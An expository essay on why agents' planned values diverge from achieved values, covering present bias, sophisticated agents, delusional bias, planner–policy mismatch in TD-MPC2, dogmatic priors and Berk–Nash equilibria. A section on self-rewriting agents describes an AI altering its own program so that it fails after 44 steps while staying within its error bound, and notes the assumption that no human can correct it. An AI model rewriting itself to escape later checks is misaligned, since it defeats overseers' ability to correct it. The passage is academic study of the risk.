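*Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) retells the economist George Akerlof's story about a parcel he kept meaning to send but put off for months, until a friend offered to add it to a larger shipment. Suppose that sending the parcel takes 10 units of effort, and that each day's delay causes 1 unit of inconvenience the next day. The agent counts immediate effort and inconvenience double. Sending the parcel today therefore feels like 20, while sending it tomorrow feels like 10 + 1 = 11, because both the effort and the inconvenience are still in the future.

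The agent decides to send it tomorrow. If it is naive, meaning it ignores its bias when predicting its own choices, it believes it will. The next day it compares 20 with 11 again and makes the same decision. If a deadline forces it to act after 30 delays, the total comes to 30 + 10 = 40, although the agent planned on 11 every day until the last.

If costs count as negative rewards, the planned value on the first day is −11, the achieved value is −40 and the optimal value is −10. The value gap is 29 and the regret is 30. The agent knew all the costs and added them up correctly, so the whole gap comes from mispredicting its own later choices.

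On each of the first 29 mornings after its decision, the agent receives a reward of −1 and still predicts a value of −11 for what follows, so its temporal-difference error is −1 − 11 + 11 = −1. Together, these errors account for the gap of 29. A naive agent could use them to correct its predictions, but in this model it doesn't.

If sending costs c, a day's delay costs x and the agent counts immediate costs b times, sending today feels like bc and sending tomorrow like c + x. The agent therefore delays whenever

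$$(b-1)\,c > x.$$

When c = 10 and x = 1, any b above 1.1 makes the agent delay. An agent that exaggerates immediate costs by 11% delays as long as one that doubles them, and only the deadline limits how much it loses.

An agent with a constant discount factor δ weighs two future dates against each other in the same way as they get closer, so it has no reason to abandon a plan unless it learns something new. Economists usually model present bias by giving a cost or benefit t steps in the future a weight of βδ^t, where β is less than 1. Immediate costs keep their full weight, so relative to later costs they count b = 1/β times as much as they would without the bias. Most of the results below set δ to 1 to isolate the effect of β.

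### Plans as paths through a graph

Kleinberg and Oren represent a task as a graph. Each node is a stage of progress, each arrow is an action with a cost, and the agent has to get from a start node to a goal. The arrows never lead back to an earlier stage. At each node, a naive agent considers every path to the goal and chooses the one that minimises

$$c(e_1) + \beta\,\bigl[c(e_2) + c(e_3) + \cdots\bigr],$$

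where c(e₁) is the cost of the next action and the other terms are the costs of the actions after it. It takes one step and then repeats the calculation from the new node.

In one of their examples, β is 1/2 and the agent has three routes. The second and third share a first step.

| Route | Costs of the steps | Real total | Total as it feels at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 |
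| Second | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 |
| Third | 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 |

The agent starts on the second route. After the first step, the rest of that route feels like 8 + 4 = 12, while the rest of the third feels like 2 + 8 = 10, so the agent switches, for a total cost of 26. It planned on a real cost of 24, so its value gap is 2, but its regret is 6. Of that regret, 4 comes from the plan, because present bias made a route costing 24 look better than one costing 20, and the other 2 comes from switching.

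A reward at the goal can lead the agent to start a task and then abandon it. Suppose the task has two steps, costing 1 and 4, and the reward is 7. With β = 1/2, the agent compares a cost of 1 + 2 = 3 with a reward that feels like 3.5, so it begins. At the second step, the cost is 4 and the reward still feels like 3.5, so it quits. It planned on a net gain of 2, before discounting, but ends with a loss of 1 from the first step.

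The losses can become much larger when delay raises the cost of the task itself. Suppose a task costs 1 today, 1.5 tomorrow, 2.25 the day after, and so on, and b is 2. On any given day, doing the task feels like twice that day's cost, while waiting until the next day feels like 1.5 times that day's cost, so a naive agent always waits. The task costs about 58 after 10 delays and about 3,325 after 20, compared with 1 on the first day. The ratio of the agent's cost to the lowest possible cost can therefore grow exponentially with the number of nodes in the graph. Kleinberg and Oren prove that whenever this ratio is high enough, the graph contains a large version of the parcel problem.

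The value an agent achieves can also depend on how it breaks ties between options. Dementiev, Fomin and Ignatiev (2021), in *Inconsistent Planning*, describe a reviewer who needs 6 hours to write some reviews but can instead spend 3 hours on a distraction and write them the next day. With β = 1/2, he counts tomorrow's 6 hours as 3, so waiting feels like 3 + 3 = 6 hours, the same as writing now. If he tosses a coin each day from Monday to Thursday, and writes on Friday if he has to, he spends 6 hours with probability 1/2 but 18 hours with probability 1/16. The average is about 8.8. They also prove that in some graphs the agent's total effort can differ exponentially depending on how it breaks ties. The tie-breaking rule therefore has to be part of the policy, because the agent's bias and the task do not always determine the value it achieves.

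### Knowing about the bias

A sophisticated agent has the same present bias but predicts its later choices correctly. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) analyses such agents with the same graphs. The agent works backwards from the goal, so at each node it already knows what it would do at every later node. It then chooses the next step that minimises b times that step's cost plus the total cost of the steps it will actually take afterwards.

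In the parcel problem, a sophisticated agent knows that it will send the parcel on the last day if it hasn't already, and it works backward from there to find when it would rather act than wait. Waiting 10 days feels like a loss of 10 + 10 = 20, the same as sending the parcel today, and a longer wait feels worse. An agent that breaks ties by acting sends the parcel at once and loses 10, while one that breaks ties by waiting sends it on day 8 and loses 18. Either way, the agent loses far less than the naive agent's 40, and exactly as much as it planned.

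Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a sophisticated agent never pays more than b times the lowest possible cost, however large the graph. Suppose this holds from every later node. Let v be the node the agent chooses next, w the next node on the cheapest path, C the agent's real cost from a node, and C\* the lowest possible cost from it. The agent chose v over w, so

$$b\,c(v) + C(v) \;\le\; b\,c(w) + C(w) \;\le\; b\,c(w) + b\,C^{*}(w),$$

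where c(v) and c(w) are the costs of the steps to those nodes. The left side is at least the agent's real cost, c(v) + C(v), and the right side is b times the lowest possible cost. The bound therefore holds at the present node too, and the same argument extends it back to the start.

#### Optimists and pessimists

People may know that they are biased without knowing how much. Kleinberg and colleagues model this with an agent that has bias b but believes its bias is b′. They prove that an agent that overestimates its bias incurs at most b′ times the lowest possible cost, while one that underestimates it can still incur a cost exponentially higher than the lowest possible.

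Even slight optimism can make the agent keep putting off the task with rising costs. Suppose b is 2, the agent believes it is 1.4, and the cost again grows by a factor of 1.5 each day. The agent predicts that it will do the task tomorrow, because 1.4 times that day's cost is less than 1.5 times that day's cost, so it waits today. The next day it actually compares 2 with 1.5 and waits again. The same happens for any believed value b′ below b if the cost grows by a factor between b′ and b. However, this is a worst case, and on many tasks a partly correct belief would help.

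An agent can also do worse when it predicts its own choices more accurately. Suppose b is 2 and the agent has two routes. The first costs 100 immediately, after which the agent can finish at once for 1 or one step later for 1.9. The second costs nothing now and 201.8 later. A naive agent expects to finish the first route for 1, so it perceives that route's cost as 201 and takes it. It then delays finishing, which brings its actual cost to 101.9. A sophisticated agent foresees the delay, perceives the first route's cost as 201.9, and takes the second. It has no value gap, but its cost is almost twice the naive agent's. Kleinberg and colleagues use a graph of this kind to prove that a sophisticated agent's cost can be nearly b times a naive agent's.

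Self-knowledge can do much more harm when the agent collects rewards than when it incurs costs. Suppose the agent can take a single reward on any of 11 days, and the reward starts at 1 and grows by a factor of 1.5 a day to about 58. With b = 2, a naive agent plans to wait until the last day. But on the day before, the immediate reward feels better than the final one, so it takes about 38. A sophisticated agent knows it would take the reward that day. It works out that it would therefore also take it one day earlier, and so on back to the first day, so it takes 1 immediately. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a naive agent always collects at least a fraction 1/b of the best possible reward, while a sophisticated agent can collect an exponentially small fraction.

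#### Removing options

A sophisticated agent may want to restrict its own later choices, as people do when they put savings in an account that charges for withdrawals. In the last example, an agent that could remove every option except the final day would get 58 instead of 1. In reward-collecting tasks, Kleinberg and colleagues show that removing even a small fraction of the arrows can greatly improve the worst case. Deadlines also help naive agents by removing later options. With a deadline after 3 delays instead of 30, the agent with the parcel would lose a total of 13.

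Offering a sophisticated agent a larger reward can make it refuse a task it would otherwise start. Suppose b is 2, the first step of a task costs 3, and the agent can then finish immediately at a cost of 3 or one step later at a cost of 5. If the reward is 9, the agent would never finish later, because the cost of 5 would feel like 10 at that point. It therefore expects to finish immediately, and it starts because the task feels like 6 + 3 = 9. If the reward is 10, it would accept the later cost, and it foresees that it will delay. The task now feels like 6 + 5 = 11, so it refuses. It becomes willing again at a reward of 11.

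### Misreading one's own motives

*Misinterpreting Yourself* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2025) studies a person who keeps breaking his plans but never concludes that he is more biased than he thought. He underestimates an undesirable motive, and he remembers what he did but not the passing impressions that led him to do it. He otherwise learns rationally. He therefore explains his behaviour by changing his beliefs about something else. For example, a smoker who smokes more than he planned may come to believe that smoking helps him concentrate.

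In a simple case of their model, a drinker's consumption equals his perceived enjoyment minus the product of the harm and the weight he gives to the future. The harm is 8. His real weight is 0.5, but he believes it is 0.75. His perceived enjoyment is the average of his settled belief about how much he enjoys drinking and the day's impression, which has a mean of 10.

If that belief is also 10, he expects to drink 10 − 6 = 4 but drinks 10 − 4 = 6. Since he is sure about his weight, he concludes that he must enjoy drinking more than he thought. The belief rises until it reaches 14. His perceived enjoyment is then 12 on average, so he drinks 12 − 4 = 8. With a believed weight of 0.75, he also expects to drink 14 − 6 = 8, so his behaviour no longer surprises him.

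He now predicts his drinking perfectly, but he drinks more than the 6 he would drink if he knew his real motives. The value gap now comes from his new false belief about how good drinking is, rather than from mispredicting his conduct.

Economists often test whether people understand their present bias by checking whether they predict their own behaviour. The drinker would pass this test, because his misunderstanding shows up only when circumstances change. If the harm rises to 12, he expects to cut down to 14 − 9 = 5 but at first drinks 12 − 6 = 6. In earlier research, experienced payday-loan borrowers mispredicted how they would respond to changed incentives. Heidhues and colleagues argue that their model fits these findings better than true self-knowledge does, but acknowledge that nobody has tested this explanation directly.

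The harmful effect depends on the unknown quantity and the day's impression pushing behaviour in the same direction. They do so in decisions about how much to consume, but not always in decisions about when to act. A worker who keeps postponing tasks may conclude that he is usually very busy. On an ordinary day he then thinks he has more time than usual and gets on with his work. In some cases this mistake exactly cancels his present bias.

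### Values that no available policy can earn

Artificial agents can mispredict their later choices without any present bias. In 2018, Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier described one such error, delusional bias, which arises when Q-learning uses an approximate value function. The form of that function limits which policies the agent can follow. For example, if the function adds a number for the state to a number for the action, it ranks the actions in the same order in every state. An agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate must then take the same action everywhere.

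Suppose such an agent reaches a junction where turning right earns 2 and turning left leads to a second junction. At the second junction, turning right earns 10 and turning left earns nothing. The agent would have to turn left and then right to earn 10, but no policy available to it allows this. Always turning right earns 2, and always turning left earns 0.

Q-learning's update does not check for this. It sets the value of turning left at the first junction to the best value at the second, which would be 10 if the estimates there were correct. An agent that acted on this value would turn left both times and get nothing. Its value gap would be 10, and it would get 2 less than the best policy it could follow. This error differs from the optimizer's curse because the maximum at each step is correct on its own, so the error would occur even without noise.

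Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier proposed storing each value with the choices it depends on. The update then combines two values only if some available policy could make both sets of choices. In the example, it would combine turning left at the first junction only with turning left at the second, giving a value of 0. They proved that their algorithms remove delusional bias, but storing the choices adds computation, and they also suggested approximate methods that need less.

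### A planner that acts and a policy that supplies the values

A related mismatch occurs in TD-MPC2, a program that learns to control simulated robots. At every step, its planner tries out short sequences of actions in a learned model and scores each one partly by the estimated value of the state it reaches. That estimate assumes that a separate policy network will choose the later actions, but the planner will choose those too. The network only suggests some of the sequences that the planner tries.

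In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the value estimates for the policy network with the average discounted return it achieved over 100 episodes without the planner. They used three training runs. The estimates were too high, and the error was much larger for robots with more joints to control.

| Task | Numbers needed to specify an action | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper standing | 4 | 15% |
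| Dog trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid on slides | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid running | 61 | 2,159% |

These percentages compare the estimate with what the network would earn if it controlled the robot. The planner controls the robot, so the value gap in the sense used here is the estimate minus what the planner earns. Suppose the estimate is 9, the network would earn 4 and the planner earns 7. The estimate is 5 units, or 125%, too high for the network, but the value gap is only 2 units.

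Lin and colleagues attribute the overestimates to the data. The program learns from what the planner does, so it rarely sees the results of actions that the network prefers and the planner rejects. They illustrate this with a small graph in which a planner looks one step ahead and overestimates the value of one of two endings. When it starts on the left, it sees a better reward on the way to the other ending, so it never visits the overrated one and never corrects the error. When it later starts on the right, the error misleads it. An agent that followed its value estimates would have gone to the overrated ending at once and discovered the error.

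They also prove that planning H steps ahead makes the performance guarantee less sensitive to value errors by at least a factor of γ^(H−1). For TD-MPC2's 3-step plans, with γ = 0.99, this factor is only 0.98, so the guarantee offers little protection against errors as large as those in the table.

Their remedy rewards the policy network during training for choosing actions that the planner would probably have chosen. This takes fewer than ten lines of code and no extra computation. The change brought the value estimates much closer to the real returns on all four tasks. It more than doubled the average score on a set of humanoid movement tasks. On seven other difficult tasks the average gain was slight, with clear improvements for the dog but not for a simpler humanoid. On two tasks, a network that only imitated the planner did nearly as well. This supports their explanation, because such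 a network does not use the value estimates to choose actions.

*Dream-MPC* shows how differently an agent can perform with its planner and with its policy network alone. On eight control tasks, TD-MPC2 scored 657 on average with its planner and 367 with the network alone. On the walking-dog task, the scores were 933 and 298. BMPC, a later program that trains its network to imitate the planner, scored 711 with the planner and 706 without it on the same eight tasks. On eight humanoid tasks, however, it scored 769 with the planner and 428 without it.

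*Dream-MPC* also repeats the value measurement on one task, a running dog, with three training runs. TD-MPC2 overestimated value early in training, but by less than Lin and colleagues had found, and underestimated it by the end. BMPC's errors were smaller. The paper concludes that the cause may be more complicated than a systematic overestimate. The result limits how far the original finding generalises, but one task and three runs are not enough to overturn it.

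A further test applied TD-MPC2's value function to the behaviour of BMPC's much better network. A version trained without a planner gave nearly the same low value to every episode. A version trained with the planner also gave values that were too low, but by much less. So although the planner creates the mismatch, it also finds good behaviour that the value function would otherwise never be trained on.

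### Trusting a successor to act

An agent's plan may depend on a successor, which is either a later version of itself or another program that it creates to continue its work. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 if anyone presses a button, with no deadline. Pressing it takes a little effort, so the agent leaves the task to its successor if it is certain that the successor will get the button pressed. The successor uses the same rule and is equally certain about its own successor, so each one waits and nobody ever presses the button.

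Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, described this problem in 2013 as the procrastination paradox. The agent plans on a value of 1 at every step but achieves 0. Without discounting, the temporal-difference error is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent's experience never contradicts its expectation. The naive agent with the parcel, by contrast, incurred a daily penalty that could have shown its prediction was wrong.

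The original version concerns agents that act only on what they can prove. Such an agent reasons that its successor will wait only if the successor has proved that someone will press the button later. If the agent accepts that whatever its successor proves is true, it can conclude that waiting is safe. But Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system containing ordinary arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. An agent that reasons in such a system therefore cannot fully trust a successor that uses the same system, and designs that try to restore this trust risk the paradox.

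One solution is for each agent to trust only successors that use a weaker proof system. The chain of trust then has to end, so some agent must press the button, but each successor can prove less than the one before. A deadline also works, because the last agent has no successor to leave the task to.

Discounting removes the paradox if the effort saved by waiting is small. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the next step is worth 0.9 now, so the agent presses the button unless waiting saves it more than 0.1. Discounting also makes the mistake detectable, because an agent that keeps waiting with a value estimate of v has a temporal-difference error of 0.9v − v, which is zero only if v is zero.

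### Agents that rewrite themselves

Discounting creates a different problem for agents that can change their own programs. Tětek and colleagues found that if such an agent's choices fall short of the best by at most ε when measured from the start, its later losses can grow exponentially. Suppose the best action always earns 1, γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1. The agent could rewrite itself into a program that works perfectly for 44 steps and earns nothing afterwards. The loss measured from the start is 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097, which is within the permitted error. By step 45, however, the agent loses all of the 10 it could still have earned.

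An agent that cannot rewrite itself avoids this if it makes a fresh choice at every step and each choice is within ε of the best from that moment. Self-modification lets an early choice remove these later checks. The limit on the growing loss also holds only on average across possible outcomes. An agent could rewrite itself to fail completely after a first observation with probability 1%. In this example, the average loss would be 0.01 × 9 = 0.09, but if the observation occurred, the agent would lose all value from the second step onwards.

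Wrong knowledge alone does not cause this growth, because an agent that optimises perfectly has no reason to adopt a program it considers worse. If its estimate of each reward can be wrong by up to ε, its loss at any time is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). If its beliefs put some of the probability on the wrong outcomes at each step, the loss is at most twice Lobel and Parr's bound on the value error.

These results rest on the strong assumptions that the agent can make any change to itself at any time, that the changes have no direct effect on its environment or rewards, and that no human can correct it. The results also describe the worst behaviour possible within the permitted error, and Tětek and colleagues stress that real agents need not behave that badly. A higher discount factor slows the possible decline. With γ = 0.99, the upper limit on the loss takes about 229 steps to grow tenfold, roughly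 ten times as long as with γ = 0.9.

The agent might accept the new program even if it foresees that it will earn nothing after step 44, because the loss looks negligible from the start. At step 45, its value gap would then be zero and its regret 10. If it had instead assumed that its later programs would choose as well as its present one, its value gap would also be 10.

Tětek and colleagues suggest studying agents that know about their own limitations, which might make them more reluctant to rewrite themselves. But they point out that this knowledge may not help, because the agent's reasoning about its limitations would be prone to the same errors as the rest of its reasoning. They also propose studying tasks with a fixed end and no discounting, and ways for human operators to correct the agent.

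## What experience corrects and what it leaves wrong

An agent can't observe its value gap directly because it never sees the value its policy achieves, but it can compute its temporal-difference error after every step. The error is positive when the step went better than the agent predicted and negative when it went worse. In expectation, the discounted sum of these errors equals the value gap with its sign reversed.

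To see why, let h₀ be the agent's present history and h_t its history t steps later. The surprise at step t is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat{V}(h_t) - \hat{V}(h_{t-1}).$$

Discounting the surprises in the same way as rewards and adding up the first T of them gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\delta_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}r_t + \gamma^{T}\hat{V}(h_T) - \hat{V}(h_0).$$

Every estimate between the first and the last cancels, because it appears once as a new estimate and once as an old one. If γ is below 1 and the estimates stay within fixed limits, the term γ^T V̂(h_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. That leaves the return, which is the discounted total of the rewards the agent actually receives, minus the initial estimate. The return averages V^π, so

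$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\delta_t\right] = V^{\pi}(h_0) - \hat{V}(h_0).$$

In the two-job example, the agent accepts the ambitious job with a rough estimate of 9. Suppose it then works out that its beliefs imply only 8, a surprise of −1 even though nothing has happened in the world. Half the time it then quits and gets 2, a surprise of −6. Otherwise it finishes and gets either 10 (a surprise of 2, with probability 0.6) or nothing (a surprise of −8), so the average surprise from finishing is −2. The average across quitting and finishing is −4. Adding the earlier −1 gives an average of −5 for the whole job, which matches the value gap of 5.

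For a given return and initial value estimate, learning changes when an agent's surprises come but not their discounted sum. Daswani and Leike consider a mildly optimistic agent in their two-state example, where moving gives a reward of −1 and every later step gives 2. Suppose this agent values both states at 0.1, has a discount factor of γ = 0.5, and moves. If it never revises its estimates, its first surprise is −1 + 0.05 − 0.1 = −1.05, and every later one is 2 + 0.05 − 0.1 = 1.95, for a discounted sum of 0.9. If it instead recognises on arrival that the second state is worth 4, its first surprise is −1 + 2 − 0.1 = 0.9 and there are no others. In both cases, the sum equals its return of 1 minus its initial estimate of 0.1.

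Without discounting, the last estimate may never shrink to zero. In the procrastination paradox it stays at 1 forever, so the whole gap between the value the agent plans on and the value its policy achieves lies in an estimate that experience never tests.

### Luck, pessimism and disappointment

A single surprise mixes chance with error. Daswani and Leike separate the two for the agent's estimate of the future as well as for its immediate reward. They assume that the old estimate was the average, under the agent's own beliefs, of the reward plus the discounted new estimate. Writing E_b for an average under those beliefs, the surprise is then

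$$\delta = \underbrace{r - \mathbb{E}_b[r]}_{\text{payout}} + \gamma\,\underbrace{\left(\hat{V}(h') - \mathbb{E}_b[\hat{V}(h')]\right)}_{\text{good news}}.$$

Payout and good news are each due partly to luck and partly to pessimism, meaning that the agent expected too little. An air passenger who had expected a crash would learn little from hearing that the engines had failed. She might even be happy overall, because a free drink had made the flight slightly better than she expected.

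Luck averages zero, so the average surprise after any history is due to pessimism alone. By the identity above, the value gap of such an agent is the negative of the discounted sum of its average pessimism along the way. The agent can overestimate its prospects only if it is too optimistic about some step it may actually take.

When an agent's estimates are correct, its surprises average zero. The identity also implies the converse, provided that future rewards are discounted and the estimates are bounded. If surprises average zero after every history the agent can reach, its estimates after those histories equal the values it achieves. An agent with a value gap will therefore have a nonzero average surprise after at least one of those histories, even if it has no regret.

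Daswani and Leike prove that an agent that has learned the optimal values but follows a worse policy is disappointed on average, or at best not surprised. Whatever action the agent takes, the optimal value of a situation is at least the average reward plus the discounted optimal value of what follows. The difference is the value lost by choosing that action. In the two-state example, the agent that has learned the optimal value but always stays has a surprise of −0.5 at every step, and the discounted surprises add up to −1. Since its estimate is the optimal value, the gap between that estimate and the value its policy achieves equals its regret, and its total disappointment measures both.

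The same thing happens on a smaller scale to an agent that explores. If it moves nine times out of ten and stays the rest of the time to explore, its average surprise in the starting state is −0.05. Daswani and Leike conclude that Q-learning will on average be unhappier than SARSA, because Q-learning learns optimal values even while it explores, whereas SARSA learns the value of what it actually does, including exploring.

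Daswani and Leike also compared their definition of happiness with data from a smartphone experiment by Rutledge and colleagues, in which 18,420 people chose between certain rewards and gambles and rated their happiness every two or three rounds. The average correlation between predicted and reported happiness was 0.56. A model based on total reward reached 0.59, so the comparison does not favour a definition based on surprise over one based on reward. Average rewards were close to zero, which makes the two definitions hard to distinguish. Daswani and Leike find better support in studies of people who won lotteries or had serious accidents. Most of these people returned to roughly their earlier level of happiness, as expected if they had learned to predict their new lives correctly.

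An agent can't judge its performance by how pleasant its surprises are. Suppose rewards are never negative, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and an agent values every situation at −10. When it receives a reward r, its surprise is r − 9 + 10 = r + 1, which is always positive. But it values all its options equally, so it has no reason to choose a good one.

An agent also can't tell from the size of a surprise what caused it. If the agent with the ambitious job expects 8 and gets 2 because it quit, it might conclude that it lacks willpower or that the job was less attractive than it had thought. The drinker who misunderstood his own motives had to choose between the same two kinds of explanation. He chose the wrong one and was no longer surprised after that.

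### What a Bayesian agent learns about its own policy

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) shows when experience is sure to remove model error. The agent starts with a list of possible environments and gives each a positive prior probability. After every step it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, which favours the environments that made its observations more likely. It values a policy by averaging the policy's values in all the environments, weighted by their current probabilities. If the real environment is on the list and the agent follows the policy, this value converges to the achieved value with probability 1, a result Leike calls on-policy value convergence.

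An agent's predictions cannot keep failing if its prior includes the real environment. Suppose the agent gives that environment a prior probability of 1/1,000. Its probability for any sequence of observations is a weighted average over environments, so it is at least 1/1,000 of the true probability. Each time the agent gives an observation half its true probability, the ratio of its probability for the whole sequence to the true one halves. This can happen at most nine times, since 2¹⁰ is more than 1,000, unless the agent gives other observations more than their true probability. Its predictions about the future under its own policy must therefore approach the true ones, and so the value it assigns to that policy approaches the true value.

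For example, suppose an agent repeatedly takes the ambitious job and always finishes. It gives equal prior probability to a success rate of 0.8 and to the true rate of 0.6, so it first values the job at 7. If 6 of its first 10 attempts succeed, the probability it gives to 0.8 falls to 0.26, and its estimate of the job's value falls to about 6.5. If 60 of its first 100 succeed, that probability falls to about 3 in 100,000.

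The guarantee weakens if the agent learns less thoroughly. Under one weaker standard, Leike proves only that the average error over time converges to zero, so large errors can still occur, but less and less often. This result also requires a limit on how far ahead the agent cares about rewards.

Leike's theorem covers only model error, because it compares the value of the same policy under the agent's beliefs and in reality. The agent can still make evaluation errors and mispredict its own behavior.

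The theorem also applies only to policies the agent follows, so it does not help an agent like Suwandi's, which predicts the results of its safe action perfectly but never learns that the untried action is better.

### The dogmatic prior

How bad this can get depends on the prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run. AIXI's list contains every computable environment, and it chooses the actions with the highest expected value. Its prior usually favours environments that a short program can simulate. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so each language gives a different prior.

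Leike and Hutter show that some of these priors make the agent follow an arbitrary policy. They start with an ordinary prior and any computable policy, and construct an environment that behaves exactly as the prior predicts as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent deviates even once, it gets zero reward forever. They call this outcome hell, and they call a prior that gives this environment a high probability a dogmatic prior.

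Suppose values lie between 0 and 1, and the agent considers the punishing environment ten times as probable as the ordinary predictions. Their probabilities are then 10/11 and 1/11. A deviation from the policy would bring nothing in the punishing environment and at most 1 if the ordinary predictions are right, so the agent values it at no more than 1/11, or about 0.09. It therefore keeps to the policy as long as it expects the policy to bring more than that.

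While the agent complies, no observation can lower the probability it gives to the punishing environment, which stays at 0.91. Both sets of predictions give the same probability to everything that happens under the policy, so Bayes' rule multiplies their weights by the same number at every step.

The prior still gives every computable environment a positive probability, so on-policy convergence applies. If the policy earns 0.2, the agent's estimate approaches 0.2 and its value gap disappears. If another policy would have earned 1, the agent's regret is 0.8. But because the agent now earns what it expects, it has no reason to suspect that anything is wrong.

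The construction extends beyond one peculiar environment. In his later proof, Leike gives every environment on the list a twin that behaves identically until the agent deviates. Leike and Hutter also show that for any computable policy, however poor, some prior makes AIXI achieve nearly the same value as that policy in every environment. AIXI needs to follow the policy only until discounting makes the remaining rewards negligible.

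A bad prior does much less damage to an agent that only predicts than to one that acts. When a predictor guesses the next symbol in a computable sequence, changing the programming language that defines its prior adds at most a fixed number of errors, because the symbols arrive whatever it guesses. An agent that acts decides which evidence it sees, so it can keep a mistaken belief by never testing it.

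Leike and Hutter describe the choices of language that lead to such a prior as unlucky or adversarial, but they also point out that researchers have found no natural choice that would rule them out. A much more ordinary prior can also make an agent stop exploring too early. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, describe an agent with two actions. The safe one always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the date never comes, and it puts most of the remaining probability on early dates, including a 25% chance that the action gives 1 from the start.

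With γ = 0.9 and values scaled so that a reward of 1 forever is worth 1, trying the uncertain action at the start is worth at least 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875. This is more than the 0.5 the agent would get from the safe action alone, so it explores. But suppose it tries the uncertain action at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the date never comes is now 102/103, and another attempt is worth at most

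$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103}\times 1 \approx 0.455.$$

The agent takes the safe action from then on, expects 0.5 and gets 0.5. If the date is really step 150, it loses half of what it could have earned from that step onwards and never finds out.

### When every available model is wrong

The convergence theorem requires the real environment to be on the agent's list. People and programs often use simpler models, none of which is exactly right. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe where learning can then end. For a single decision-maker, a Berk–Nash equilibrium is a strategy together with a belief that meets two conditions:

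- The strategy is the best one according to the belief.
- The belief gives positive probability only to the models that best fit the data this strategy produces.

They measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the agent takes action x with probability σ(x), the misfit of a model θ is

$$K(\sigma,\theta) = \sum_x \sigma(x)\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\ln\frac{Q(y\mid x)}{Q_\theta(y\mid x)}\right],$$

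where y is what the agent observes, Q(y|x) is its true probability and Q_θ(y|x) is its probability under the model. The average is over what really happens. Actions that the agent never takes have a weight of zero, so a model can be completely wrong about them at no cost.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the behaviour of Bayesian agents settles down, it settles at such an equilibrium. In their learning model, agents maximise their immediate expected payoff, and small random changes in payoffs keep behaviour from jumping when beliefs change slightly. When the list contains the truth and the data identify a single best model for all actions, the agent ends up with correct beliefs.

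In one case, a buyer makes offers to sellers without knowing what their goods are worth. Suppose half of used cars are bad, worth 3 to the buyer, and their owners will accept 2. The other half are good, worth 11, and their owners will accept 6. The buyer can offer 2 or 6. An offer of 2 gets only the bad cars, for an average profit of 0.5 × (3 − 2) = 0.5. An offer of 6 gets all the cars, which are worth 7 on average, for an average profit of 7 − 6 = 1.

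The buyer mistakenly believes that asking prices have nothing to do with quality. The effect of this mistake depends on what the buyer observes. If it learns the value of every car, whether or not it buys, it correctly learns that half the sellers accept 2 and that the average car is worth 7, so it expects to gain 0.5 × (7 − 2) = 2.5 from an offer of 2. If it instead learns the value only of cars that it buys, and has been offering 2, it thinks that the average car is worth 3.

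| Offer | Real average profit | Expected profit if the buyer sees every car's value | Expected profit if it sees only the cars it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | −3 |

In both cases the buyer settles on an offer of 2 and has a regret of 0.5. With full information its value gap is 2, so on average it does worse than it expects by that amount. It never corrects the mistake, because none of its models links price to quality and it can only attribute the poor results to bad luck. With less information its value gap is zero. Seeing only bad cars has lowered its estimate for its own offer to the correct value, but has also made it badly underestimate the better offer.

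The agent's own behaviour can also produce evidence for a false belief. Esponda and Pouzo analyse an instructor who praises or criticises students after a test. The students' results depend only on chance, so a better result tends to follow a poor one, and a worse result tends to follow a good one. Because the instructor mostly criticises poor results and praises good ones, he concludes that criticism helps and praise does harm, and he ends up criticising even some above-average results.

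An agent may also fail to settle on a single action. In another of their examples, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10. At a price of 2 it would sell 34 units on average, for a revenue of 68, and at a price of 10 it would sell 2 units, for a revenue of 20. Its models all understate how strongly sales respond to price. If it always charges 2, the best-fitting model predicts a revenue of 100 from charging 10, so it tries the high price. If it always charges 10, the best-fitting models predict more revenue from charging 2.

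In the only equilibrium, the monopolist charges 2 in 35 cases out of 36. The best-fitting model then predicts a revenue of 66.7 from either price, which is also the actual average revenue. The monopolist's frequent small underestimates at the low price balance its rare large overestimates at the high price, so it has no value gap on average, but its regret is 1.3.

### Optimism as a bound on regret

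In most of these examples the agent undervalues something it doesn't try. Deliberate optimism prevents this. If the planned value is at least the optimal value, then

$$V^{*} - V^{\pi} \;\le\; \hat{V} - V^{\pi},$$

so regret is at most the value gap. An agent that keeps its estimates optimistic while shrinking the gap to zero must end up with no regret. By the surprise identity, the gap is also the agent's average total disappointment. An optimistic agent therefore can't go on doing badly without also being disappointed, and its disappointments show it which estimates to lower.

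Choosing the highest of several unbiased estimates leads to accidental overestimation. On average, the highest estimate is at least as high as the best option's true value, but in a particular case the agent may underestimate the best option so badly that even its highest estimate is below that value. Deliberate optimism is meant to prevent this every time.

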